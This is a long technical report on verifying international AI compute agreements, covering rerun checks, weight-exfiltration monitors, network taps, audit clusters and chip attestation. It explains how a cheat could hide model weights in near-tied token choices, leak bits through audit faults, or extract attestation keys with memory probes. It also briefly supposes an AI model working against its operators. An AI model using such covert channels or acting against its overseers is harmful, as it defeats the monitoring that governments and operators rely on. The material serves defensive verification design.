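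Choi and colleagues report that their tests caught every attack known from the proof-of-learning literature. But they simulated the attackers, and they describe their methods as "not provably robust". They also assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them secret, which rivals would not accept.

Shavit thinks the verifier has one advantage, because the prover has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can therefore keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. Keeping tests secret would be hard in an audit cluster, though, because the prover will want to inspect any program that handles its weights.

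### Why a rerun gives different numbers

Even an honest rerun may not match the original result, because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up billions of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies.

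Cankaya traces the order to several causes. The circuits of each chip model add numbers in fixed groups. Nvidia's A100, for example, adds eight products at a time to a running total when it works in one common number format. Software determines the rest of the order by selecting among many kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. Its selection depends on the software version and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. In one comparison, moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed the values inside a model by 1–5%.

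Batch size matters most in practice because it changes from moment to moment with the number of users. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, with all deliberate randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same question asked 1,000 times.

Because of these differences, a verifier can't simply compare hashes, which won't match even if the prover is honest. But if the verifier accepts small differences, the prover can hide something in them. In training, the usual approach is to compare the rerun's error with the distance the weights moved. If a segment moved the weights by 10 units and the rerun ends 0.2 units from the declared checkpoint, the error is 2%. The two sides have to agree on the largest error they will accept. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer reruns blocks of training or inference inside a secure enclave,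 a protected area of a processor, and also accepts the numbers if they are close enough.

### Accepting small differences

Inference allows a tighter comparison, because a language model's output is a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every possible token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can generate the same ones. In the DiFR method, the verifier then calculates

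gap = total of the token that the verifier would have picked − total of the token that the prover reported.

For an honest prover, the gap between the highest total and the reported token's total is almost always zero. Suppose the verifier gets totals of 5.30 for "large", 5.28 for "big" and 3.10 for "green". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02 if the prover reported "big", but it is unlikely to explain the gap of 2.20 if the prover reported "green". The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs it knows to be honest.

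For this check, the prover only has to fix and record the seeds. The verifier also needs less computing time to check a text than the prover needed to generate it, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. In that pass it typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia A100 and H200 chips. They simulated a dishonest or careless prover by changing one setting at a time, such as storing the weights with 4 bits each instead of 16. A prover might secretly do this to free chips for undeclared work, since the smaller model needs fewer of them. The method distinguished the 4-bit versions from honest ones within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Subtler changes,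 such as storing intermediate results less precisely, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The results were worse when the verifier had to allow for different hardware. Honest runs of the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, differed so much between A100 and H200 chips that the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness. Combining the scores differently solved this, and so did using the same hardware on both sides. With one popular software package, honest runs produced differences about as large as those from one of the deliberate faults, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. The parties to an agreement would need to settle in advance which setups count as honest, and every setup they allow makes it easier to cheat undetected.

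The prover can also record a fingerprint of the model's internal values, compressed to a few numbers. With these fingerprints, a verifier needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit model. But a fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text, because a prover can write any text, run the model over it and record the fingerprints. The verifier needs the seeds to rule that out.

In these tests the cheater mostly did not try to evade detection. The exception was a prover, simulated by Karvonen and colleagues, that adjusted the randomness of a degraded model so that its text looked as predictable as the original's. This defeated a simpler statistical test, but DiFR still detected the cheating.

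A more determined cheat who controls the server could smuggle out information through the choice of tokens. Whenever two tokens are almost tied, the cheat can pick one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1, and over enough replies could send out the whole model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calculates an upper limit on this leak. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some point in a reply, at most log₂ k bits can leak there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Added up over the replies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit is less than 0.5% of what the channel could otherwise carry, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. This is a worst-case calculation, and nobody tried to carry out the attack. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in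 the list of contributions.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, simulated attackers who didn't know the seed and attackers who did, and who could therefore confine their changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also happen. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Replies with suspicious mismatches raise the score, replies without them lower it, and an alarm goes off when it reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts, the model and the software stay as they were during calibration.

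| Model | Honest tokens that differ on rerun | Honest replies with at least one difference | Attacker without the seed: median replies until alarm | Attacker with the seed, at the highest rate tested: share caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 | 0% |

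The monitor quickly caught every attacker without the seed, but on the two noisier models it missed almost all the attackers with the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 paper's rule for dangerous tokens, raising an alarm at the first such token. This flagged at least 98% of the honest streams and none of the attackers without the seed. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2025 paper didn't specify how to turn suspicious tokens into an alarm, but it shows that the results depend heavily on that step.

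On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the undetected attacker sent 0.03 bits per token. A typical 600-token reply would carry about 18 bits, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 14 replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that small secrets could get out but think such rates might slow the theft of a whole model enough. Whether they would depends on the traffic. If each of the 17 billion replies that Cankaya's reference fleet sends a day carried 18 bits, a one-terabyte model would leak in under a month. The monitor might catch a leak spread over so many replies, but a test with 250 replies cannot show whether it would.

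### Repeating the run exactly

Cankaya proposes removing the tolerance. He reran inference on rented chips and found that most of the variation isn't random. Once he had fixed the conditions, the reruns matched to the last bit, even on a different card of the same chip model. The only random behaviour he found came from "atomic" additions, where parallel parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Few modern inference kernels use them. He tested models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, and only some models with weights stored as low-precision whole numbers failed to match exactly. Switching to another kernel fixed this for one of them.

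The prover therefore needs to record five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among its chips
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it adds one whole number per step to the log. The prover can commit to its internal values by hashing a few from late in the calculation, since these depend on nearly everything computed before them. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares hashes.

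Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's chips on ordinary processors. For one type of building block in the small model Qwen3-4B, the program matched the results of four chip models (A100, L40, L40S and H100) to the last bit. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values compared. So a verifier may be able to check inference without AI chips, which eases the problem that nobody can prove such chips clean. Nobody can prove ordinary processors clean either, but each side can at least bring its own.

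Recomputing inference takes a modest amount of work. Rerunning 3,200 requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. Cankaya's figures suggest that about 30 server processors could do this every day, including a tenfold allowance for imitating the rounding. At the same speed, recomputing the 100 training segments in the earlier example would keep about 20,000 processors busy for a year, so the verifier would need AI chips or much shorter segments.

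Exact replay can also miss secret requests that a prover slips into a batch. Extra requests can reveal themselves because a larger batch can change the rounding, but in Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference to the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some neighbouring batch sizes also gave identical results when the model was writing its answer. The content of the other requests never affected the result, so a verifier could at best learn how many there were. Some developers now use kernels that give the same result at any batch size, which makes reruns easier but hides secret requests completely. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require the prover to use kernels whose results vary with batch size.

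He ran both sides of these tests himself, so the prover was honest. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper by the vendor of the product of that name, also claims bit-exact inference, using custom kernels on fixed types of chip. These claims do not involve an opponent.

For training, the best evidence comes from *ReplayAudit*, which fine-tuned three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using software that forces a fixed order of addition. All 2,100 training steps were identical on replay, and the accuracy of the two smaller models stayed within 0.011 percentage points of normal training. The prover was honest in these replays as well.

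The fixed order made training steps 9–13% slower. In the worked example, that slowdown would use three to four times as much compute as rerunning 300 segments, and it is around the 10% limit Cankaya sets for a whole verification system. The slowdown may shrink. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that its V4 model uses deterministic kernels with minimal overhead, and Cankaya writes that developers of the largest models already prefer such methods because they make training more stable and errors easier to reproduce. But the 9–13% figure comes from fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, and it may not hold for a run on 30,000 chips, which have to add up their results across a network at every step.

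### Proofs without a rerun

Every method so far reruns the computation somewhere, and the prover has to load its weights there. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The prover commits to its weights, runs the model and produces a short mathematical proof that the output came from those weights. The verifier can check the proof on its own computer and learns nothing about the weights, so neither side needs an audit cluster.

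A checker can verify a calculation without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final product with C times r. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C will almost certainly give a different answer. Most of the work in a language model consists of such multiplications. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this method and add cryptography so that the checker never sees the tables.

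Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. ZKTorch, a more general system from 2025, took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to Karvonen and colleagues. These speed tests used honest provers, but that matters less here than for the statistical methods, because the protection against cheating is mathematical and doesn't depend on a list of known attacks.

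Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. This seems too pessimistic, because it multiplies the 803 seconds for one proof by 2,000, as if every token needed its own proof. Proving a single pass can cover a finished reply. That would take about a quarter of an hour, which might be acceptable if only a small random sample of replies were checked.

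Proofs at this speed would be far too slow for training. The pass that zkLLM proved takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, which one chip from the opening example would finish in 0.13 seconds, so the proof took about 6,000 times as long as the computation. If training were no harder to prove than inference, a proof for just 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would need about 60 times as much chip time as the run itself. Choi and colleagues rejected cryptographic proofs of training as impractically slow in 2023, and on these figures such proofs would still be too slow.

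Even a much faster proof system would, like random reruns, cover only the jobs that the prover declared. The verifier needs another way to know that the declarations are complete.

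## Network taps on a data centre

An undeclared job is of little use to a prover unless data and instructions can enter the data centre and the results, such as a trained model or its answers, can leave. If network taps copy the traffic on every link between the data centre and the outside world, and declared jobs account for everything that leaves, an undeclared job cannot deliver its results. Taps could therefore help with subgoal 2A, which recomputation alone cannot check.

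The most detailed design comes from two related papers. Cankaya and colleagues describe a Secure Gateway Device, a box that records the traffic on a data centre's external links. A working paper that Cankaya published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 23 June 2026 builds a complete verification system around such taps. Neither has been built, and the gateway has run only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much.

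### One request from end to end

Suppose a government has agreed that its companies will run only models on an approved list. One company serves a model to customers from a cluster whose network links are tapped, and a customer asks the model to summarise a report.

A server at the edge of the data centre decrypts the incoming request. The gateway sits just behind that server, where the traffic is readable. If the company also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the company keeps the keys for later. The request passes through the gateway to the chips, and the reply comes back the same way, usually one token at a time. The tap inside the gateway handles this exchange as part of a continuous stream that also contains file transfers, administrators' logins and other customers' requests.

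The tap cuts the stream into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. Suppose a group is 150 packets and each packet holds one token. If the summary is 120 tokens and the next customer's reply is 70, the first hash covers the whole summary and the first 30 tokens of the reply. The second hash covers the reply's remaining 40 tokens and whatever comes next.

The two sides have to agree on how many packets to group under each hash. Hashing every packet separately would produce an enormous number of hashes to store. If one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would require rerunning the whole month's work. Very small groups would also let the verifier guess the contents. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash every possible one-token packet in advance and look up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised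 chip could guess sequences of up to about seven plausible tokens in a month. They recommend using at least ten tokens per packet, or larger groups.

The hashes leave the building on an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same hashes. Each side records the arrival times itself, because the last digits of a timestamp from the tap could carry hidden information. The company computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, keeps the plaintext, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request.

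Weeks later the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the one that covers the summary. Cankaya describes what happens next:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes to the audit cluster over a link that carries data only inwards.
2. The prover supplies the plaintext, the manifest entries and the details that a rerun needs, such as the batch size.
3. Each side's machine in the cluster separately reassembles the packets and checks that they give the challenged hash.
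4. Each machine reruns the declared model on the request and compares the result with the recorded reply.
5. Each machine checks the job against the agreement, for example whether the model is on the approved list.
6. The machines compare verdicts. If they agree, the cluster releases the verdict to both sides.

In the example, the prover has to supply both customers' requests because the group contains parts of both replies. If nothing looks suspicious, the verdict might consist only of the challenged hashes. Otherwise, it could list the hashes of the suspicious data, so even an accusation would reveal very little.

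A prover that cannot produce plaintext matching a hash fails the audit outright. A rerun that gives a different reply is less conclusive, because an honest error could also cause the difference. If the machines in the cluster get different results from each other, the cluster releases no verdict and the two sides have to find out why.

The verifier can also re-examine old hashes for as long as the prover keeps the plaintext, so a prover who cheats has to fool the software inspectors will use in a few years as well as today's.

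### How each side checks the other's devices

The verifier's tap reads the prover's traffic inside the prover's building. The prover wants to be sure that only hashes leave the tap, the verifier wants to be sure that the prover does not alter them in transit, and neither trusts the other's chips.

Cankaya's solution relies on fibre splitters. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light enters each. A splitter contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. One splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes and would notice if the tap sent anything else.

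A rigged tap might send correct hashes but hide a message in their timing or in some property of the light. The prover therefore places its own device on the line to read the hashes and resend them at times the tap does not control. This device could change the hashes, so a second splitter after it returns a copy to the verifier's equipment for comparison with what the tap originally sent. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. Each side keeps its own machine and checks the other's output for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas in warhead inspection each side wanted the last private look at a shared machine.

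The gateway must also stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic that leaves the data centre. The sender can freely choose some of the numbers in network packets, so the gateway overwrites these with random ones. Whoever picked the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device commits to a number, and then both reveal their numbers. If the prover's number is 1011 in binary and the verifier's is 0110, the gateway uses 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random, and both can check through their splitters that the gateway used it. The devices generate these numbers in bulk beforehand, so the process doesn't delay the traffic.

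A one-way link needs equally simple parts. The sending end has a laser and no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector and no laser. The prover can put splitters on the link to confirm that no light travels backwards.

The audit cluster is harder, because its machines have to run large AI models on the prover's secrets. Cankaya proposes at least three machines. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. They come from different suppliers, run different software, and receive identical copies of every input. Together they might fill only three server racks. They would sit inside the prover's data centre with no other connection to the outside, so the plaintext would never leave the site. The protection fails if the machines share a weakness, such as a flaw in software they all use. Aircraft and railways already use duplicate computers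 that compare results, but mostly to catch accidental failures.

Even a government's own machine is hard to secure if it contains AI chips that somebody else made. Cankaya splits each machine into a simple controller, which its owner can secure, and a fast executor that nobody has to trust. The controller gives the executor the request but not the reply that the prover recorded, so a sabotaged executor can't pass by repeating that reply and has to do the calculation. A research system called TrustGuard suggests that the controller could be small. It used a separate checker to approve a processor's results before release, and the checker's prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware description code. But the design relies on everyone trusting the one checker.

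Cankaya would replace the audit cluster with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. At zkLLM's speed, 100 chips, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 replies a day from a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that if all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's replies broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as much chip time per proof, if the trend in zkLLM's tests continues. However, these proofs use whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, so they would not confirm a reply bit for bit.

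### Why faults need a budget

The rule that all machines must agree still allows the verifier's machine in the audit cluster to leak one bit. The machine can read the prover's weights but can't send them out, because the other machines would not produce the same message. It can, however, deliberately give a wrong answer, so that the verdicts disagree and no message leaves. If it does this whenever a certain bit of a secret key is 1 and works normally whenever that bit is 0, the verifier outside can infer the bit from whether a message arrives.

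With 3,200 separate verdicts a day, a machine could send out a 256-bit key in under two hours. To do so, it would have to fail about half its checks, which would be obvious. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults are normal and to treat any more as suspicious, but he doesn't specify a number.

A fault budget limits the leak, but each fault can reveal more than one bit because the verifier also learns which check failed. A single fault among 3,200 checks can convey almost 12 bits. If the cluster released one combined verdict a day at a fixed time, at most one bit a day could leak through faults.

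The budget can also help a prover cheat. The prover's own machine sees every false record the audit finds, and can fake a fault to block the verdict. In the earlier example of 3,200 checks and 0.1% false records, the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the prover can fake two faults without consequences, the verifier must find at least three, and the chance falls to 62%. Raising it back to 95% would take about 6,300 checks. A combined daily verdict would make this worse, since one fault could block a whole day's findings. Investigating every disagreement would close the loophole, but it would also mean investigating every honest malfunction.

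### What can still get out

The gateway is useless if the prover can send data around it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the tapped links are the only way out and leave it to others to ensure this. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how well a verifier could seal a guarded building. The defences become much cheaper if the two sides tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second instead of requiring a perfect seal. At 5 kilobits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take more than three years. According to the post, a mix of shielding, sensors and unannounced inspections should be able to keep leaks to that rate, but this view is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the combination.

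Much more data could leave through the tapped link, hidden in the model's replies, because a prover has some freedom in choosing tokens if reruns match only approximately. Cankaya and colleagues put the worst case for 200,000 chips at about 40 megabits a second. That rate is 8,000 times the leak of 5 kilobits a second through the walls, and would be enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the attacker controls every reply. The estimate of just under a month, given in the discussion of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor, assumed less traffic and a lower leak per token. Sealing the building more tightly would achieve little until reruns are exact or very nearly exact.

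*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that measures this freedom directly. A device called an interlock records commitments to the encrypted traffic, and the prover must later show how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less unexplained data the output can carry. The prediction does not have to match the output exactly, but the parties would have to agree on how much unexplained data to allow.

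Some forbidden jobs also produce very small results. The answer to a military planning question may be a single word, which even a slow leak could carry. Outside taps work best against a prover that wants to remove something large, such as a model. A prover could also train a model in secret and leave it on disks inside the building until the agreement ends, unless the verifier had a way to check or wipe the memory.

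Taps on the links between chips would help here, because a large training run has to exchange data over them. But these links carry far more data than the links to the outside, and most of the traffic is intermediate numbers that make little sense without the prover's explanation. Delays on these links also slow down the chips. Cankaya therefore treats internal taps as an optional second layer that copies random samples.

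### The practical requirements

Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months, so the system can't use new chips, which take years to develop, or parts that don't already have a supply chain. It must be largely automatic, because he expects it to screen millions of jobs a day. Inspectors also need to be able to change the tests without replacing hardware.

His cost limit of 10% of the monitored hardware is looser than the one in an earlier note: Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, asked for less than 5% and ideally 1%. Published estimates cover four parts of the system:

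| Part | Estimated upfront cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on links to the outside | under 0.01% of the data centre | total traffic is at most about 100 times the customer traffic |
| Disks to keep a year of traffic from 100,000 chips | about €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre | no compression, and a 200-byte wrapper around every token |
| Shielding, jamming and sensors against hidden channels | under 1% of the cluster | a three-week survey |
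| Taps on internal links (optional) | 0.2–1.5% of the data centre | random samples only |

Together, these come to at most about 3.5% with internal taps and 2% without, which is well within the 10% limit but possibly above the 1% ideal. The storage figure should fall a lot in practice, because the prover could compress the data and put many tokens into one packet. Hashing is also cheap. The 100,000 chips would send out about 320 gigabits a second, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a programmable chip costing around $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using about 13% of its circuits. But the table leaves out guards, inspectors, installation and the audit cluster, and wages could be a large part of the cost of a system that has to run for years.

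Cankaya requires guarding because he thinks no seal or sensor alone can give full assurance against a capable government. He wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters the data centre or touches a device. Inspectors would also examine splitters and other simple parts at random. If a proper examination would destroy a part, they should be able to replace it at short notice and take it to a laboratory. Guards and inspectors from different backgrounds would watch each other. A government therefore could not keep its rival's people out of its data centres by choosing taps.

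Internal taps will probably not meet the deadline. Many of the shortest links are copper, and a copper cable's signal can't be split the way light can. Cankaya thinks tapping copper would be expensive, need chip makers' help, and take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Fibre links between racks are easier to tap, but engineers still have to find out whether the signal stays strong enough after a splitter takes part of the light. A retrofit could therefore plausibly cover only the outside links within months.

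### Taps already in use

Many organisations already tap networks at high speed. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices from the American company Arista to copy, timestamp and store traffic on its trading network. European financial rules require timestamped records that can serve as evidence. Roughly 100 communications providers have installed a probe from the company Subsentio for court-ordered surveillance in the United States. From 2021 until May 2026, an American government memorandum required federal agencies at its highest logging level to keep 72 hours of complete network traffic.

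Cankaya and colleagues cite the stock exchange as a setting where people try to deceive the monitors. Traders do hide their intentions. In 2013 an American regulator ordered Panther Energy Trading and its head, Michael Coscia, to pay $2.8 million for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The exchanges' monitoring systems show that the hardware is fast and reliable enough to provide evidence in legal disputes.

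Deutsche Börse's taps and lawful interception don't show that taps work against the owner of the building. Deutsche Börse taps its own network, and a trader may send misleading orders but cannot open the cabinet, cut the power or lay a second cable. In lawful interception, the network provider hosts the probe and the suspect is one of its customers. In an AI agreement, the party under suspicion owns the building, the cables and the power supply, and may have the help of its intelligence services.

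The exchange and the police can also read the traffic, and nobody expects them to prove to traders or suspects that their equipment leaks nothing. An AI verifier would get only hashes, so it would need the audit cluster and the cross-checks, which have no equivalent at a stock exchange. A court can also settle a trader's dispute over the evidence, whereas two rival governments would have to create a court to settle theirs.

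### What nobody has built or measured

Cankaya and colleagues write that "empirical validation of the setup is still required", and they want specialists in computer and physical security to attack it. Between them, the two papers leave these questions open:

- **Real traffic.** Nobody outside the operators seems to know what enters and leaves an AI data centre. The low cost of outside taps depends on customer requests and replies making up at least about 1% of the total. It is also unclear how much of the rest, such as logins and diagnostics, a rerun could ever explain.
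- **A hardwired gateway.** The most advanced device for cleaning hidden messages out of traffic is NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University made by reprogramming a commercial network switch. A treaty would probably need a simpler device with its functions fixed in the circuits, and nobody has made one.
- **Installation.** The papers describe a system that is already running. They do not specify how rivals would install the taps and the audit cluster without giving either side a chance to tamper with them.
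- **Power.** The equipment needs electricity in a building that the prover controls. The prover could cut the supply, and power cables are themselves a possible route for hidden signals.
- **The verifier's end of the line.** Someone has to decide where the hashes arrive and who guards the cable. If the two sides' processors in the gateway disagree, they also need an alarm that neither side can block or fake.
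- **The number of audit clusters.** With one in every data centre, the plaintext never travels, but guards have many places to protect. A shared one would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets there.
- **The size of violation that matters.** Nobody has worked out how much secret computing would give a cheat a real advantage, so the tolerable leak is a guess.

Network taps also conflict with ordinary security, because operators of sensitive data centres want to encrypt as much traffic as possible, while the audit cluster eventually needs the plaintext. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports possible conflicts with the encryption requirements of Security Level 5, a standard meant to protect AI data centres against the most capable governments. It mentions workarounds but gives no details.

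Most of these are engineering problems, and some look cheap to investigate. Cankaya and colleagues think that a server, a gateway and a small audit machine would be enough for a representative demonstration. It could settle questions about speed and compatibility, but would reveal little about installation, power or guarding, which become difficult only in an adversary's building.

### Objections from readers

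Cankaya posted a draft of the working paper online and asked readers to point out mistakes. One reader replied that exact reruns would require every piece of software in a data centre to behave identically every time, and that a single update could break this. The reader argued that developers would move serious work to chips without monitors, because the requirement would burden permitted work as well as forbidden work. Cankaya answered that inference software already behaves identically under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, arguing that spot checks would be impossible there because each step depends on the one before. The claim about spot checks seems too strong, since Shavit's scheme reruns single segments of training from saved checkpoints.

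False alarms are a more serious problem. Cankaya wants AI programs in the audit cluster to judge whether a permitted model has served a forbidden purpose, and such programs make mistakes. If they screened a million replies a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. If ten other replies broke the rules and the programs flagged them all, about 1% of the alarms would be genuine. Two readers pointed out that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. The covert-adversary argument's assumption that one detection is enough would therefore not hold here.

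The problem mostly concerns rules about what a model may be used for. A rerun can show, without any judgement, whether a model is on an approved list. An agreement could therefore start with a list of approved models and add rules on forbidden uses later, even though Cankaya considers forbidden uses the hardest violation to detect and designed the system with them in mind.

Another reader asked about training spread over several data centres, which sends huge amounts of data over long cables that are hard to guard. Cankaya called this an edge case, because future clusters will probably be large enough to train a model on one site, and suggested randomly sampling traffic on the links if necessary. If small sites are enough for training, as Harack and colleagues assumed, long-distance links would be one of the main things to monitor.

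One reader noted that the design assumes only governments and companies might cheat. If an AI model worked against its own operators through permitted channels, rerunning its computation would reproduce its traffic exactly, and the threat of sanctions might not deter it. Taps between governments are not meant to solve that problem, so a treaty motivated by fear of such models would need another safeguard against it.

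Others would prefer to start with something simpler. One suggested distinguishing training from inference using measurements that cloud companies already collect, and sending inspectors when the result is unclear. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* instead tests restricting how fast chips can exchange data, so that they can answer requests but cannot train a large model together. It calls taps a "similar but more involved approach". A speed limit reveals far less about the work than a tap does, but it does not require giving an audit cluster access to anyone's secrets.

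The last objection is about undeclared data centres (subgoal 2B), which would have no taps. A reader argued that the system needs a chip-tracking method that both sides trust, even if it doesn't need trusted chips. Cankaya, who had left this out, agreed that it matters. He thinks the solution is more political than technical.

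## Chips that attest to their use or report their location

Network taps can only monitor data centres that the verifier knows about. If AI chips could report their location and software, a verifier could also look for hidden data centres. Nvidia's latest chips can already sign a statement about their own software (attestation), and the company offers a program that estimates which country a chip is in. Nvidia developed these features for its customers and, more recently, for American export officials. A compute agreement would have to use them between rivals, with one side owning chips that the other side's companies designed.

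### How attestation works

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a server without letting the server's owner read the customer's data. The customer's program runs in a secure enclave, whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. Before sending anything secret, the customer checks that the enclave is genuine and is running the expected software. Going by *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and by Nvidia's description of its own service, the check works roughly like this:

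1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip, with a certificate that traces it back to a master key that only the manufacturer holds.
2. As the chip starts up, it hashes each layer of its software, such as the boot code and the firmware. These hashes are its measurements.
3. A program on the server asks for the measurements, and the chip signs them with its key.
4. A checking service, which Nvidia runs for its own chips, confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It then compares the measurements with values that Nvidia recorded when it built the software.
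5. The service returns a pass or a fail.
6. The server's main processor provides a similar report on its part of the enclave. The AI chip releases the encryption keys for the session only if the whole chain of reports is valid.

A chip with altered firmware would fail the check. But the measurements cover only the software the chip loaded at the start, not what that software did afterwards, and approved system software can train a forbidden model as easily as a permitted one. To check a declared workload, the two sides would also have to agree on a logging program and include it in the measurements. The attestation would then show that the logging program was running, and the log would show what the chip had computed.

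Relying on a chip's reports requires trusting its manufacturer. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of AI models, assumes that Intel's processor and Nvidia's H100 chip both work as described. In an agreement between the United States and China, the Chinese government would have to believe that Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, had not built in a back door or given the American government a copy of their master keys. The American government would have to believe reports from chips in Chinese buildings, where Chinese engineers could take the chips apart.

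### When the owner is the opponent

Chip makers designed confidential computing to protect customers from a cloud company's staff and from hackers who have broken into its software. They did not expect the cloud company to attach probes to its own servers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, reports that Nvidia's list of threats excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to reach the memory inside. *PAL\*M* also excludes devices inserted into the memory connection and the physical swapping of chips.

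Since 2025, academic researchers have published several attacks of this kind on the enclaves of server processors. They placed a small, inexpensive device between the processor and its memory, which let them read or alter the encrypted data passing through. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same string, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Some of the researchers recovered the key that signs attestation reports.

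An owner who has that key can run any software and sign a report that lists the approved measurements. The checking service will find a valid signature and the right values, and pass the report. A physical attack that may expose a cloud customer's data also makes the machine's reports worthless to a treaty verifier, who could not detect the problem from the reports.

Manufacturers are closing some of the gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the fast links between chips, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both. The attacks are also harder to use on a large scale, because each server has its own keys. An owner who wanted to disguise a run on 30,000 declared chips, eight to a server, would probably have to extract keys from 3,750 servers. If one technician could do one server a day, 40 technicians would need about three months.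 A government could probably keep such an operation secret, but a company would find it hard.

### Hardware built for verification

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are an attempt to design equipment for this opponent from the start. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to each AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the chip and checks its work against agreed rules. The secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor and protects them against tampering. The design would be open source so that every party could look for back doors.

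One example rule limits the FLOP that many chips use together. Under the agreement in the opening example, the guarantee processors could add up their counts and sign a statement that a run had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, without revealing the model or the data.

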